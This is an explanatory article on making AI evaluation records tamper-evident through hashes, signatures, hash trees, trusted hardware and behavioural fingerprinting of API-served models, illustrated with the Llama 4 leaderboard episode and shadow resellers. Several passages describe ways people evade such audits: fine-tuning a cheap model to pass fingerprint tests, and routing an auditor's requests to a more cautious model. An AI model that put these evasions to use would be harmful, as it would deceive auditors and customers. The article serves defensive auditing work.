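# Tamper-evident records of AI model evaluations: signed attestations, remote attestation and transparency ledgers

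## What an evaluation record must prove, and the tools for proving it

In an AI evaluation, someone sends a model a fixed set of inputs, labels its outputs and reports a score. Developers publish these scores as evidence of how capable or safe a model is, and customers, researchers and regulators rely on them. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and repeat the test. A closed model is harder to check because the public can reach it only through the developer's servers. Outsiders then have little besides the developer's word that the test took place, that nobody has edited the result since, and that the tested model is the one customers now use.

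Tamper-evident evaluation records are meant to let outsiders check some of what they would otherwise have to take on trust. An evaluation record describes one test run: the model, test set, test code, settings, outputs and score. Cryptography can bind these parts together so that an outsider can detect later changes, and some designs also let the outsider confirm which model ran. Outsiders can do this without seeing the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces and that developers guard closely. Most of the tools come from older fields such as software distribution, web security and cloud computing.

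### The contents of a record

Suppose a developer announces that its closed model refused 470 of 500 harmful requests, a refusal rate of 94 percent. The claim has a definite meaning only if the record behind it contains at least eight fields.

| Field | What it holds in the example |
|---|---|
| Weights | The exact parameter files of the tested model |
| Tokenizer | The table that turns text into the number codes the model reads |
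| System prompt | The standing instructions that precede every request |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.7 (how much chance enters the choice of each word), one answer per request |
| Test code | The program that sends the requests, and the rule that labels each answer a refusal or not |
| Test set | The 500 harmful requests |
| Transcripts | Each request with the model's full answer and its label |
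| Score | 470 refusals out of 500 |

Published results often lack several of these fields. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gathered results for 22,235 models in 31 reporting formats. Averaged across the formats, only 23 percent of entries gave the temperature and only 27 percent named the platform that ran the model. These gaps matter because changing almost any one field can change the score, even when everyone is honest.

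An evaluation record should identify the exact weights tested, because developers often store a model's weights at lower numerical precision to save memory and keep the same model name. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. It scored 51.4 percent with 4-bit weights and 58.9 percent with 16-bit weights, though the two set-ups also differed in how much text the model could take in at once. The record should also identify the tokenizer, because a different one would convert the same request into different numbers for the model to process.

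The system prompt can matter far more. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 36 biology prompts of varying risk, five times each, under four different system prompts. Amazon Nova Pro refused nothing under three of them and 86.7 percent of requests under the fourth, which told the model to refuse when in doubt. Refusal rates for two Claude models varied by at most 6.7 percentage points, apparently because a filter in Anthropic's service, outside the model, blocked most of the requests that counted as refusals. If a filter produces the refusals, even a perfect description of the weights omits what determined the score, so a record of a closed service should name its filters in addition to the eight listed fields.

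Sampling settings introduce chance into the results. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four small open models at four temperatures, with five random seeds at each. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of prompts whose label changed between seeds rose from 5.1 percent at temperature zero to 23.6 percent at temperature 1.0. Temperature zero is supposed to remove chance, but Larsen attributes the remaining changes to rounding differences on graphics chips and noise in the labelling. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on harmful prompts that it refused when it always chose the most likely word. At temperature 1.0, 4.3 percent of samples were coherent answers that did not refuse. At that rate, 500 requests would produce about 20 such answers, two thirds of the 30 non-refusals in the example.

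Test code includes the labelling rule, which is usually a second language model acting as judge. Llama 3.1 8B refused 83.1 percent of Larsen's prompts according to one judge and 79.3 percent according to another, a difference of 19 refusals in 500. A single judge's verdict can also change with the wording of its instructions. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two instructions with the same meaning but different wording led to opposite majority verdicts in 5 of 20 cases, though this is a small sample. The largest difference comes from Weidener and colleagues, who had to decide whether to count the label "non-responsive" as a refusal. In one condition, counting it changed DeepSeek R1's refusal rate from 15.0 to 93.3 percent on the same answers. One of the three judges had applied that label to long, substantive replies it failed to classify.

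An evaluation record must do more than name the test set and the transcripts. When Batzner and colleagues reran benchmarks from HELM, a public evaluation suite, one recipe selected different test items from the official run because a data-processing library had changed the row order. In another benchmark, the official record gave Pythia, an open model, scores of zero for answers that turned out to be empty, while the local rerun produced real but poor answers. The totals alone could not have revealed either problem. Evaluation researchers have begun to standardise this item-by-item data. The OpenEval format in *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), for instance, has separate entries for the test item, the response, the model and the score.

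### Five ways a record can mislead

A complete record can still be false. The 470 in the example could mislead readers in five ways, and they call for different defences.

Someone may alter the record later. After an unfavorable news story, for example, an employee might change the original figure of 440 to 470, or delete 30 embarrassing transcripts and adjust the total.

Or the developer may have invented the score without running a test. Even if the developer allows a rerun, it is a weaker check than it seems. If the model refuses each request independently with probability 94 percent, two honest runs of 500 requests will differ by about six refusals on average, so an auditor who gets 463 refusals has not shown that the score was invented.

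The developer may have tested a different model from the one it sells, for example by running the 500 requests on a more cautious version. It may also have tested the right model in good faith and then updated it, in which case the record is accurate but out of date.

Selective reporting is hard to catch because every line of the published record can be true. Suppose a model refuses each of 500 requests with probability 92 percent. Its expected score is 460, and it will score 470 or more in about one run in 18. A developer who runs the test twenty times and publishes only the best result has about a two-in-three chance of reporting at least 470. *RFC 9943*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, is the internet standard for public ledgers of signed statements (an architecture known as SCITT). It acknowledges that issuers can submit some of their statements and withhold the rest.

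Finally, different readers may receive different records. The regulator's copy might report 470 refusals, while the copy for a customer who dislikes refusals reports 410. Each copy is complete and consistent, so neither reader will notice the discrepancy until they compare them. This is called equivocation, a term Birkholz and colleagues apply to a ledger operator that gives out conflicting proofs of what its ledger contains.

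### Hashes

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short, fixed-length output called a digest. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Under NIST's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2015), the US government's specification, such a function is secure if nobody can feasibly find a message that matches a given digest, or two different messages with the same digest. Any change to the message will, as NIST puts it, "with a very high probability" produce a different digest.

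In the example, the developer hashes its weight files to get a model digest, which identifies those exact weights without revealing them. It can also hash the 500 requests, which is useful when publishing the test set would be dangerous or would let other developers train on the questions. An auditor who later receives the requests in confidence can hash them and check whether they are the ones the developer committed to.

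A digest hides its input only if the input is hard to guess. The score in the example has only 501 possible values, so anyone can hash them all and look for the match. To prevent this, designers mix in a random string, called a salt, before hashing. A digest also changes when the same weights are saved in another file format, even though the model answers exactly as before. Finally, a digest doesn't identify who made it, and the employee who changes 440 to 470 can compute a new one for the edited file in moments.

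### Digital signatures

A digital signature identifies the record's author. The developer generates two linked keys, keeps the private key secret and publishes the other. To sign the record, it hashes the record and computes a signature from the digest and the private key. Anyone with the public key can then check that the matching private key was used to sign this exact record. If an outsider changes 470 to 480, the check fails. The reader still needs a reason to believe that the public key belongs to the developer, which usually means trusting whoever vouches for it.

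A signature protects data only from the moment of signing. NIST's *Integrity authentication* glossary entry describes this protection as assurance that data "has not been modified since" the signature was created, so an invented 470 passes the check as easily as a measured one. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026), a proposal from the software company JFrog for signed logs of AI coding agents, states that a valid signature shows which signer produced the content, but not that the signer included every relevant fact or that the claims are true. The signed wrapper also does not prevent anyone from deleting the whole record.

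A signature also does not stop the signer from signing conflicting records. A developer can sign a record of 440 refusals in March, then sign one of 470 in June with the same date on it, and both will verify. Anyone who holds both files has strong evidence against the developer, since nobody else could have made those signatures, but most readers will only ever hold one. A public append-only ledger is meant to give everyone the same list of what each issuer has signed.

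### Hash trees

A hash tree, or Merkle tree after its inventor Ralph Merkle, lets an auditor check the developer's 500 transcripts one at a time. If the developer hashed them all as one file, the auditor would need all 500 to check any of them. In a hash tree, each transcript gets its own digest, called a leaf. The developer hashes the leaves together in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until only one digest, the root, is left. If a record changes, so do its digest and every digest above it. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* illustrates this with a tree of four records.

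Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *RFC 9162*, the specification for public logs of website certificates, define the two steps like this, where || means joining two strings end to end:

- leaf = HASH(0x00 || record)
- node = HASH(0x01 || left child || right child)

The different first bytes keep anyone from passing off an internal node as a record. To prove that a record is in the tree, the prover supplies only the other hashes the checker needs to recompute the root from that record. In the worked example with seven records, the proof for the fourth consists of three hashes: those of the third record, the first pair, and the last three records together. The checker hashes the fourth record, combines the result with each of these in turn, and compares the final hash with the root.

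For 500 transcripts, a proof needs at most nine hashes, or 288 bytes with SHA-256. So the developer can sign the root on the day of the test, keep the transcripts private, and let an auditor pick some later. If the developer had counted 50 harmful answers as refusals, a random sample of 20 transcripts would include at least one of them with a probability of about 88 percent. The developer could not swap in a better answer without making the proof fail, but the auditor would still have to read the answers and notice the wrong label. The proofs would not expose transcripts that somebody invented before building the tree, and the auditor would see only plausible refusals in them.

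### Trusted execution environments

Hashes, signatures and trees protect data that already exist. Showing that the data came from a real run on a particular model requires evidence about the computation itself. The main practical candidate for providing it is a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated part of a processor that shields code and data from the machine's own operator. Schnabl and colleagues describe it as "a small, shielded, encrypted computer inside a computer". The chip hashes the firmware and the software that the TEE loads, and signs these hashes, called measurements, with a secret key that nobody can extract. Through this process, known as remote attestation, someone elsewhere can check the signature and whether the measurements match software they know and accept.

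The test with the 500 requests would run roughly as follows. The developer sends its encrypted weights into the TEE, and an auditor sends in the test code and the requests. Software inside the TEE hashes everything it receives, runs the test and counts the refusals. The chip then signs one statement containing the digests and the refusal count, 470. This process gives the developer no opportunity to type in a score and keeps the weights hidden from the auditor.

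If the software hashed the weights on an ordinary disk and loaded them a moment later, the operator could swap the file in between. The design in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) avoids this by hashing the copy already in protected memory. It also uses the hash tree to reduce the number of hardware signatures, which are slow to produce. When four parties submit inputs together, the TEE makes a leaf for each party and signs only the root. Each party can verify its own leaf with two further hashes, without learning anything about the others' data.

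A trusted execution environment (TEE) requires everyone to trust the company that made the hardware. Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge this about their own prototype, which depends on Amazon's cloud hardware, and they cite known attacks on TEEs, including tricks with memory addresses and leaks through side effects such as timing. A TEE's proof also covers only one run, so a developer can run the sealed test twenty times and publish only the certificate for the best result. Proof of which weights were tested in March doesn't establish which weights are serving a customer in June, unless the machine that serves the customer also produces a proof.

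### Two meanings of "attestation"

The word "attestation" has two senses in these literatures, and Birkholz and colleagues quote both without choosing between them. In the hardware sense just described, which comes from a NIST cloud security guide, an attestation is a digital signature over "a set of measurements securely stored in hardware", which the requester then validates. In ISO/IEC 17000, the international vocabulary for certification and inspection, it is a statement, based on a decision, that someone has demonstrated that "specified requirements" are fulfilled.

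In the example, a chip that signs the model digest and the number 470 attests in the hardware sense, but its signature doesn't establish whether 470 is enough. An audit firm that signs a letter stating that the model meets a 90 percent refusal requirement attests in the certification sense, though it may have relied on a slide deck. Either kind of attestation can exist without the other. A developer that advertises an "attested evaluation" could mean a chip's signature or an auditor's opinion, and the buyer should ask which. The standard recommends qualifying the word whenever the context leaves room for doubt.

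### Detection is not prevention

A tamper-evident record shows when it has been altered, but it may still be easy to alter. Tamper resistance, under NIST's *Tamper resistant* entry, means making alterations difficult or costly. NIST's *blockchain* entry describes a chain with both properties. The cryptographic link from each block to the previous one makes the chain tamper-evident, and adding later blocks makes the older ones harder to modify. A signed evaluation record on the developer's own server is tamper-evident but has little tamper resistance, because the developer can edit or delete it at any time.

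A tamper-evident log also needs people to check it. Crosby and Wallach build this into their definition in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*. They assume that the log's keeper is untrustworthy, and that auditors keep it honest by repeatedly demanding proof that old entries are still there and that the log is consistent with what it showed before. Without auditors, nobody collects the evidence of tampering. Laurie and colleagues likewise write that their public logs do not prevent the issue of bad certificates but let the affected parties detect them, and even that depends on the log showing everyone the same contents. According to Birkholz and colleagues, transparency "does not prevent dishonest or compromised Issuers" but holds them accountable. How useful this accountability is depends on who reads the log and what they can do about a lie.

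An authentic record can still describe a poor test. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of how judge models react to rewording, describes construction errors in which some answer keys contradicted one another, so a judge model that reasoned correctly and consistently was marked wrong on nearly half of one group of items. Even an accurate log of that test would contain misleading scores. The paper recommends also reporting what a program with no understanding would score. On the 500 harmful requests, a program that answers every message with "no" would score 500.

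## Llama 4 on a public leaderboard, and how outsiders test which model an API serves

### The Llama 4 entry

On 5 April 2025 Meta released two open-weight models, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised Maverick with a score of 1417, enough for second place on LMArena, a public leaderboard formerly known as Chatbot Arena. Visitors to LMArena put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer, and the platform converts the votes into ratings on a scale like the one used in chess. The sentence that gave Maverick's score attributed it to "an experimental chat version", which was different from the version people could download.

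On 8 April, LMArena confirmed that the leaderboard entry, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", was a model Meta had customised to appeal to human voters. Its statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), said Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head contests. In these, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the experimental version gave longer and more heavily formatted answers, with frequent emoticons. LMArena then tested the downloadable version, which came 32nd. The Decoder took the episode as evidence that such rankings are easy to manipulate, and arbitrary when they are not tied to clearly defined tasks.

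Of the five ways a record can mislead, this is the one where a developer tests one model and releases another. It is a fairly mild case because nobody invented any votes, Meta had used the word "experimental", and Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions. Readers mistakenly thought the score described the model they could download. They found out within days because Maverick's weights were public and LMArena could test them itself. With a closed model, LMArena could have tested only whatever Meta's servers returned. If the leaderboard entry had included a digest of the tested model, anyone who downloaded and hashed the released files would have seen the mismatch on the first day.

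The policy that LMArena (2025) published on 27 May restricts the public leaderboard to models that the public can use, as open weights, through an API or in a public service. If a company enters an endpoint built on someone else's model, it must disclose which model and keep the endpoint unchanged while it is listed. The platform, since renamed Arena, keeps the restriction to generally available models in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026). Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* contains the rule closest to the Maverick problem. A developer that tests a model before release "must confirm in writing" that it is identical to the one it intends to release. This makes a false claim attributable, but someone still has to detect any difference between the two models. If Arena determines that they differ, it removes the model until it can test it again.

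### Twenty-seven private variants

Three weeks after the Llama 4 release, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) alleged a wider problem with the leaderboard. The study covers 2 million contests between January 2024 and April 2025, involving 243 models from 42 developers. Cohere, which presents the study as its own work, also has models on the leaderboard. The main finding is that a few developers could test many variants of a model in private and publish only the best result. The study also reports that they could retract scores. In the most extreme case, Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4.

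This is selective reporting, and it can raise a score even if every variant is equally good. LMArena ratings have a margin of error, which was 27 points either way in one example from the dispute. Suppose a developer enters 27 identical copies of one model, and each copy's rating has a 95 percent margin of that size. On average, the highest-rated copy will score about 28 points above the model's true rating. More votes per copy would reduce both the margin of error and this gain.

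LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejects the claim that private testing can add 100 points or more, arguing that the number came from a simulation whose spread the researchers chose arbitrarily. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, falling towards zero as new votes arrive. It also says that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could test models this way, and that Cohere had tested nine since January 2025.

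LMArena's statistical argument seems right if the developer releases the variant that won, because new votes on the same model then correct for a lucky score. If the developer releases a different variant, as Meta did, new votes don't correct the advertised score. The argument also leaves out the other 26 results. Under the May policy, if a developer tested more than ten variants in parallel, a score stays "provisional" until 2,000 new votes have come in after release. This addresses luck, but the developer still privately receives the scores of variants that never appear in public, and only some kind of advance registration, such as the public ledgers discussed later, would show how many of these variants there were.

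### A fingerprint from one-word answers

Customers may reach a closed model through a reseller, who has a financial reason to pass their requests to a cheaper model. Researchers have therefore looked for a behavioural fingerprint, a statistical profile of a model's answers that identifies it through an API.

In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) tests which model an API serves by using the fact that language models are bad at choosing at random. When asked thirty times for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answered 47 and Llama 3.3 mostly answered 53. The full set has ten such requests, including a random letter, a favourite colour, a random city and a coin flip. Each is made in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, which gives 40 combinations, or "cells". The check has four steps.

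1. Enrol a reference. The auditor puts the questions to a deployment it trusts, such as the developer's own API, and records how often each answer occurs in each cell.
2. Sample the endpoint. The auditor picks some of the cells and asks the suspect endpoint each question repeatedly, at temperature 1.0.
3. Measure the distance. For each cell the auditor computes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of frequencies, then averages over the cells.
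4. Accept the claimed identity if the average is at or below a threshold, and reject it otherwise.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far two probability distributions P and Q lie from their midpoint M:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(x) log₂[P(x) / M(x)] + ½ Σ Q(x) log₂[Q(x) / M(x)], with M(x) = ½[P(x) + Q(x)]

The sums run over every possible answer x, and a term with zero probability counts as zero. The result is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common. For example, if the reference always returns 42 while the endpoint returns 42 half the time and 47 half the time, the divergence is about 0.31.

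A low threshold rejects honest endpoints, because two samples from the same model never match exactly, and a high one accepts impostors. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where these two mistakes are equally common. To estimate it, Bruckner collected answers from 165 models through OpenRouter, which gives access to many companies' models, and split each model's answers into two halves. Comparing the two halves from each model gave 165 genuine trials, and comparing halves from different models gave 27,060 impostor trials. The equal error rate was 7.3 percent with all 40 cells and rose as the number of cells fell.

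| Cells used | Queries, at 15 per cell | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 23.3% |
| 4 | 60 | 13.2% |
| 8 | 120 | 10.6% |
| 16 | 240 | 9.5% |
| 32 | 480 | 8.4% |
| 40 | 600 | 7.3% |

A 240-query audit costs between a few hundredths of a cent and a few cents, depending on the model. All 326,047 answers in the study cost $34.44.

A test with a 7.3 percent error rate is good enough to pick out endpoints for a closer look, but not to support an accusation. If 50 of 1,000 endpoints served a model other than the one advertised, the test would flag about 46 of them and about 69 of the other 950, so most of the flags would be wrong.

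The same model also answers somewhat differently when another company runs it. OpenRouter often sends requests for one model to several hosting companies, so Bruckner could compare 34 pairs of hosts. The median divergence between two hosts of the same model was 0.227, compared with 0.140 between two halves of one model's answers and 0.463 between different models. Ten of the 34 pairs were further apart than the closest 5 percent of different-model pairs. Even GPT-4 on Microsoft's Azure and GPT-4 from OpenAI were 0.392 apart. When the reference came from a different host, the chance that a genuine trial scored lower than an impostor trial fell from 97.1 to 88.0 percent. These differences can have legitimate causes, such as lower numerical precision or a recent update, and the divergence doesn't show which cause applies.

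Two limits matter especially for evaluation records. First, Bruckner had to leave out models that always reason before they answer, including OpenAI's o-series, because their one-word answers come from a different process. Second, the auditor needs a reference that it already trusts. An auditor checking a reseller can use the developer's API, but one who suspects the developer of testing one model and selling another has no independent reference unless they ran the test themselves and fingerprinted the model at the time.

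### Facts at the edge of a model's knowledge

A second method uses a model's recall of facts. Most models answer questions about common facts correctly, and none answers consistently about very obscure ones. For some questions in between, one model keeps giving the same answer, sometimes a wrong one, while others answer differently. *KBF* (Knowledge-Boundary Fingerprinting; Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) builds an audit from these questions. One probe is the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane, which GPT-5.4 reliably gives as 126 °C. The audit checks only whether the endpoint's answers match the reference model's, so the answers need not be correct.

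To build the probes, the auditor asks the reference model to propose numerical facts in 15 subject areas, from drug half-lives to chromosome counts. The auditor keeps a question if the reference gives matching answers on repeated queries and, usually, if a small, cheap model gives a different one. The auditor then asks the reference every question again and counts how often it contradicts its stored answers. The auditor uses this count to calculate p₀, a cautious upper estimate (a one-sided 99 percent confidence bound) of how often the reference disagrees with itself. The auditor then puts the same questions to the suspect endpoint. If k of its n usable answers disagree with the stored ones, the auditor computes the probability of at least k disagreements when each answer disagrees with probability p₀, and flags the endpoint if that probability is below 5 percent.

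In the main test, which covered 16 models, Fang and colleagues detected all 155 substitutions in which the substitute came from the same price tier or a cheaper one. They had no false alarms when they tested the 16 models against themselves, or in 28 further self-tests in September 2026. Zero false alarms in 44 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6.6 percent. They detected only 72 of 85 substitutions in which the substitute was more expensive, because a stronger model often has the knowledge that the weaker one has, but a reseller has little reason to make that swap.

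These results do not show how much better KBF is than the one-word method, because Bruckner's error rate covers every pairing of 165 models, including close relatives, and Fang and colleagues did not test the one-word method. They tested IRIS, another audit that relies on random choices, and it raised 4 false alarms in 16 self-tests. They argue that random answers depend on the temperature and the serving software as well as the weights, and that a fixed factual answer changes much less often. KBF also works on models that reason before answering. It costs more than the one-word method, at about $7 to build probes for six flagship models, then $0.24 for one audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.67 for GPT-6 Astra.

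A reseller can also divert only some requests to a different model. In simulations that replayed stored answers, two rounds of KBF caught this 95 percent of the time once the diverted share reached a threshold, which ranged from 15 to 55 percent depending on the pair of models.

KBF can also reveal that a model has changed since it was tested. Fang and colleagues retested 11 endpoints after 179 days, and ten still matched their original answers. For the eleventh, GLM-5, disagreement rose from 4.2 to 16.5 percent. Something behind that endpoint had changed, but the test cannot distinguish new weights from a new serving set-up.

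### Same file or same behaviour

A model digest and a behavioural fingerprint can both identify a model, but they can give conflicting results. Comparing digests shows whether two files are bit-for-bit identical, while comparing fingerprints shows whether two endpoints respond alike to a particular set of questions.

| What the developer or host does | Model digest | Behavioural fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
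| Saves the same weights in another file format | Changes | Stays the same |
| Stores the weights at lower precision | Changes | May stay within the normal range |
| Fine-tunes the model slightly | Changes | May stay within the normal range |
| Adds a system prompt or filter | Stays the same | May change |
| Swaps in a much cheaper model | Changes | Usually changes |

A digest that changes because of a new file format is a false alarm, but lower precision is less clearly harmless. KBF flagged none of the nine hosts that served models at reduced precision, which its designers consider a strength because they want to avoid accusing honest resellers. But reduced precision can lower a test score, as the Llama 3.1 results from Schnabl and colleagues suggest. An endpoint can therefore pass the identity check and still perform worse than the published score indicates.

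A small fine-tune is the harder problem for safety claims. Suppose the developer whose model refused 470 of 500 harmful requests later retrains it lightly, and it then refuses only 400. The retraining might not change the model's favourite number or its memory of boiling points, so both fingerprints could still match. A dishonest host could also train a cheap model to imitate the expected answers. Bruckner argues that imitating a model on arbitrary everyday questions amounts to running it. But Fang and colleagues cite a study, GhostPrint, in which a fine-tuned cheaper model passed fingerprint tests that use fixed questions. Both methods therefore depend on fresh questions that the host cannot recognise, and Bruckner has not yet tested whether the fingerprint stays the same when the questions are reworded.

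The digest does not have this weakness, but a customer cannot compute it because the weights are on someone else's machine. The customer needs the machine's owner or its hardware to attest to the digest.

### Resellers that fail the test

Behavioural fingerprints have already turned up suspicious endpoints. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that sell access to models such as GPT-5 in places where the developers don't offer it. They found 17 such services used in 187 research papers and tested eight models on each of three services, for a total of 24 endpoints. To identify the models they used LLMmap, a tool that sends a fixed set of questions and finds the closest match in a library of known models. Eleven endpoints (45.83 percent, a figure later papers cite) matched a different model from the one advertised. Another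 three (12.5 percent) matched the right model but at an unusually large distance.

Some of the mismatches behind the 46 percent figure are probably misidentifications rather than fraud. Four of the 11 point to a newer or larger relative of the advertised model, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, and a reseller would be unlikely to make that swap to save money. The error rate of the tool, LLMmap, is also disputed. Zhang and colleagues measured 3 percent false alarms and 5 percent misses on endpoints they had set up themselves. Fang and colleagues, who were promoting a rival method, got 5 false alarms in 16 self-tests, and 19 in 30 once they added system prompts and other ordinary settings. Some of the remaining cases look more serious. Two services sold a "GPT-5" whose closest match was GLM-4-9B, a small open model, and one sold a "GPT-4o-mini" that resembled Qwen2.5-7B. Zhang and colleagues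 treat a match to a different model as evidence of substitution, not proof, and they do not extend the result to the other 14 services.

For anyone who relies on published scores, the more worrying result is that all three services' Gemini-2.5-flash endpoints matched the genuine model's fingerprint but performed differently from the official API. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the official API scored 83.8 percent and the three services about 37 percent. On one set of harmful requests disguised by a jailbreak, the official model's answers scored 0.90 for harmfulness and the services' about 0.67. A researcher who ran this safety test through one of the services would have reported Gemini as safer than the official model was. Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause of these differences.

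KBF's own survey of resellers found fewer problems. It flagged 12 of 42 endpoints on eleven platforms, and ten of the 12 were for Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, the two most expensive models in the survey. Seven platforms sold Opus at both a lower and a higher price. KBF flagged the lower-priced version on five of them and the higher-priced version on one. One would expect this pattern if resellers substitute models to save money, although Fang and colleagues do not say so.

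### Signing each exchange

All these methods infer a model's identity from its answers. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) instead proposes that the API provide direct evidence by attaching a signature to every response. Guan calls the signed object an attestation, though it doesn't require special hardware.

The client asks for the attestation in its request and can include a random number, which makes it harder to pass off an old response as a new one. The server converts the request to a standard form, so that spacing and field order make no difference, and hashes it. It hashes the response in the same way and signs the two digests together. The client recomputes both digests from what it sent and received, then checks the signature against the public key of the issuer, the party that signed. If the answer arrives piece by piece, as chatbot answers usually do, each piece's digest goes into a running hash:

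chain(i) = SHA-256(chain(i−1) || digest of piece i)

Anyone who drops, adds or reorders a piece changes the final value. Companies between the client and the model sometimes have good reason to alter a request or an answer, for example to remove personal data. In AEX, they sign a record linking the digests from before and after the change. In Guan's prototype, which used a simulated model on a single computer, checking a complete response took only about half a millisecond.

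In the running example, an auditor who sent the 500 harmful requests through such an API would hold 500 signed exchanges. The signatures would prevent the developer from disowning a harmful answer and the auditor from making one up. The scheme would also help against shadow APIs if the client insists on the original developer's signature, because a reseller that answers with a cheaper model can sign only with its own key.

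Guan says the signature doesn't prove which weights produced the answer, whether the server added a hidden prompt, or whether the answer is true. API responses usually include a model name, which the signature covers, so a developer that gives a false name has signed a false statement. But a developer could recognise requests from the auditor's account, send them to a more cautious model and sign every answer correctly. Guan suggests that auditors also run a fingerprint test on the signed answers, or that the developer sign them inside a TEE that has first proved what software it is running.

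## Signing a model and its test results with software supply-chain tools

A signed API response ties an answer to a company, but not to a particular set of weights. Users of software packages similarly want to know that a download is the one the publisher built and tested, and the software industry has standard formats for signing a package together with facts about it. Since 2025 AI companies have been adapting these formats to models, and a developer can use them to sign an evaluation record.

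### One identity for many files

A large model is usually a folder of files, including weights, configuration files and a tokenizer. If the developer signed each file separately, users would have to check many signatures, and could end up with files from different versions even though every signature was valid. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends a single signature over a list of all the files, called a manifest.

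1. Hash each file. Several processors can share this work, and for extremely large files they can hash portions separately.
2. List every file with its digest, in a fixed order and layout.
3. Compute one more digest, the root hash, from the list.
4. Sign the list.

For the running example, the manifest might look like this, with the digests shortened:

```
config.json                           5d0e...a2
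tokenizer.json                        71bc...09
weights-00001-of-00002.safetensors    e4f7...33
weights-00002-of-00002.safetensors    08aa...c6

root hash                             9f2c...41
```

To check a download, a user verifies the signature, hashes the files on disk and compares each digest with the list. If someone has replaced the tokenizer, its digest won't match. A user who needs only some of the files can check only those, which helps when a site offers the same model in several formats. CoSAI advises checking again just before the model is loaded. It also advises signing as early as possible, which for an evaluation record means before the test, because an insider could alter the model between training and publication.

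The root hash can serve as the model digest. It covers the tokenizer as well as the weights. Adding a harmless file to the folder also changes the hash, so the developer has to decide which files count as the model.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) turned this method into a specification, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the signature sits in its own file, so it works with any model format. Developers can sign with a company certificate, a plain key pair or Sigstore, a service described below.

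NVIDIA is the clearest adopter of the specification. According to CoSAI, it has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop the specification, lists Google's Kaggle as also adopting it. In ralphbean's *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*, a contributor to the signing project wrote that Hugging Face, the largest public site for open models, had no feature for signing the files it receives, though a model's producer could upload their own signature. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos wrote in *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (March 2026) that developers still rarely bind their claims about a model to its files cryptographically.

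### The statement, the envelope and the key

A model signature establishes who released the files. CoSAI distinguishes this from claims about how a model was made and claims about its properties, such as a benchmark score. All three kinds of claim can use the format of in-toto, an open-source framework for signed records about software that separates the content of a claim from the signature around it.

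The content is called a statement, and has three main parts. The subject identifies the thing the claim is about by its digest. The predicate is the claim itself, and the predicate type is a label that tells software which fields to expect in the predicate. For the test with 500 harmful requests, a developer could write:

```
{
  "subject": [{
    "name": "example-model",
    "digest": { "sha256": "9f2c...41" }
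  }],
  "predicateType": "urn:example:model-evaluation:v0.1",
  "predicate": {
    "testSet": {
      "name": "harmful-requests",
      "items": 500,
      "digest": { "sha256": "3b7e...d0" }
    },
    "testCode": {
      "version": "2.3.1",
      "digest": { "gitCommit": "a41c...8e" },
      "judge": "example-judge-2026-02"
    },
    "settings": {
      "temperature": 0.7,
      "answersPerRequest": 1,
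      "systemPrompt": { "sha256": "c05d...17" },
      "serviceFilters": "none"
    },
    "transcripts": { "rootHash": "e618...5b" },
    "score": { "refused": 470, "total": 500 },
    "finishedOn": "2026-03-12T14:05:00Z"
  }
}
```

The example omits the opening line, which marks the file as an in-toto statement. The subject covers two of the eight fields that an evaluation record needs, the weights and the tokenizer. The predicate covers the other six and adds an entry for filters outside the model. The transcripts appear only as the root of a hash tree, which keeps them private. The judge model has a name but no digest, because a developer that rents its judge from another company can't hash the weights.

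The statement then goes into a Dead Simple Signing Envelope (DSSE). According to DevGuard, a software security tool, the envelope holds the encoded statement, a label for its format, and one or more signatures. The signature covers the whole statement, including the model digest, so attaching the same score to a different model makes verification fail. An auditor who watched the test could sign the same statement as the developer.

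The remaining problem is that a thief who copies a long-lived signing key can sign in the developer's name until somebody notices. CoSAI illustrates this danger with the SolarWinds attack. Sigstore avoids long-lived keys. The signer's computer creates a new key pair, and the signer logs in with an existing account. Sigstore then issues a certificate, valid for a few minutes, that links the new key to that account. The computer signs the envelope and discards the private key, and Sigstore records the signature in a public log. The account can also belong to an automated process. Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024) gives the example of a GitHub repository and its package-publishing workflow.

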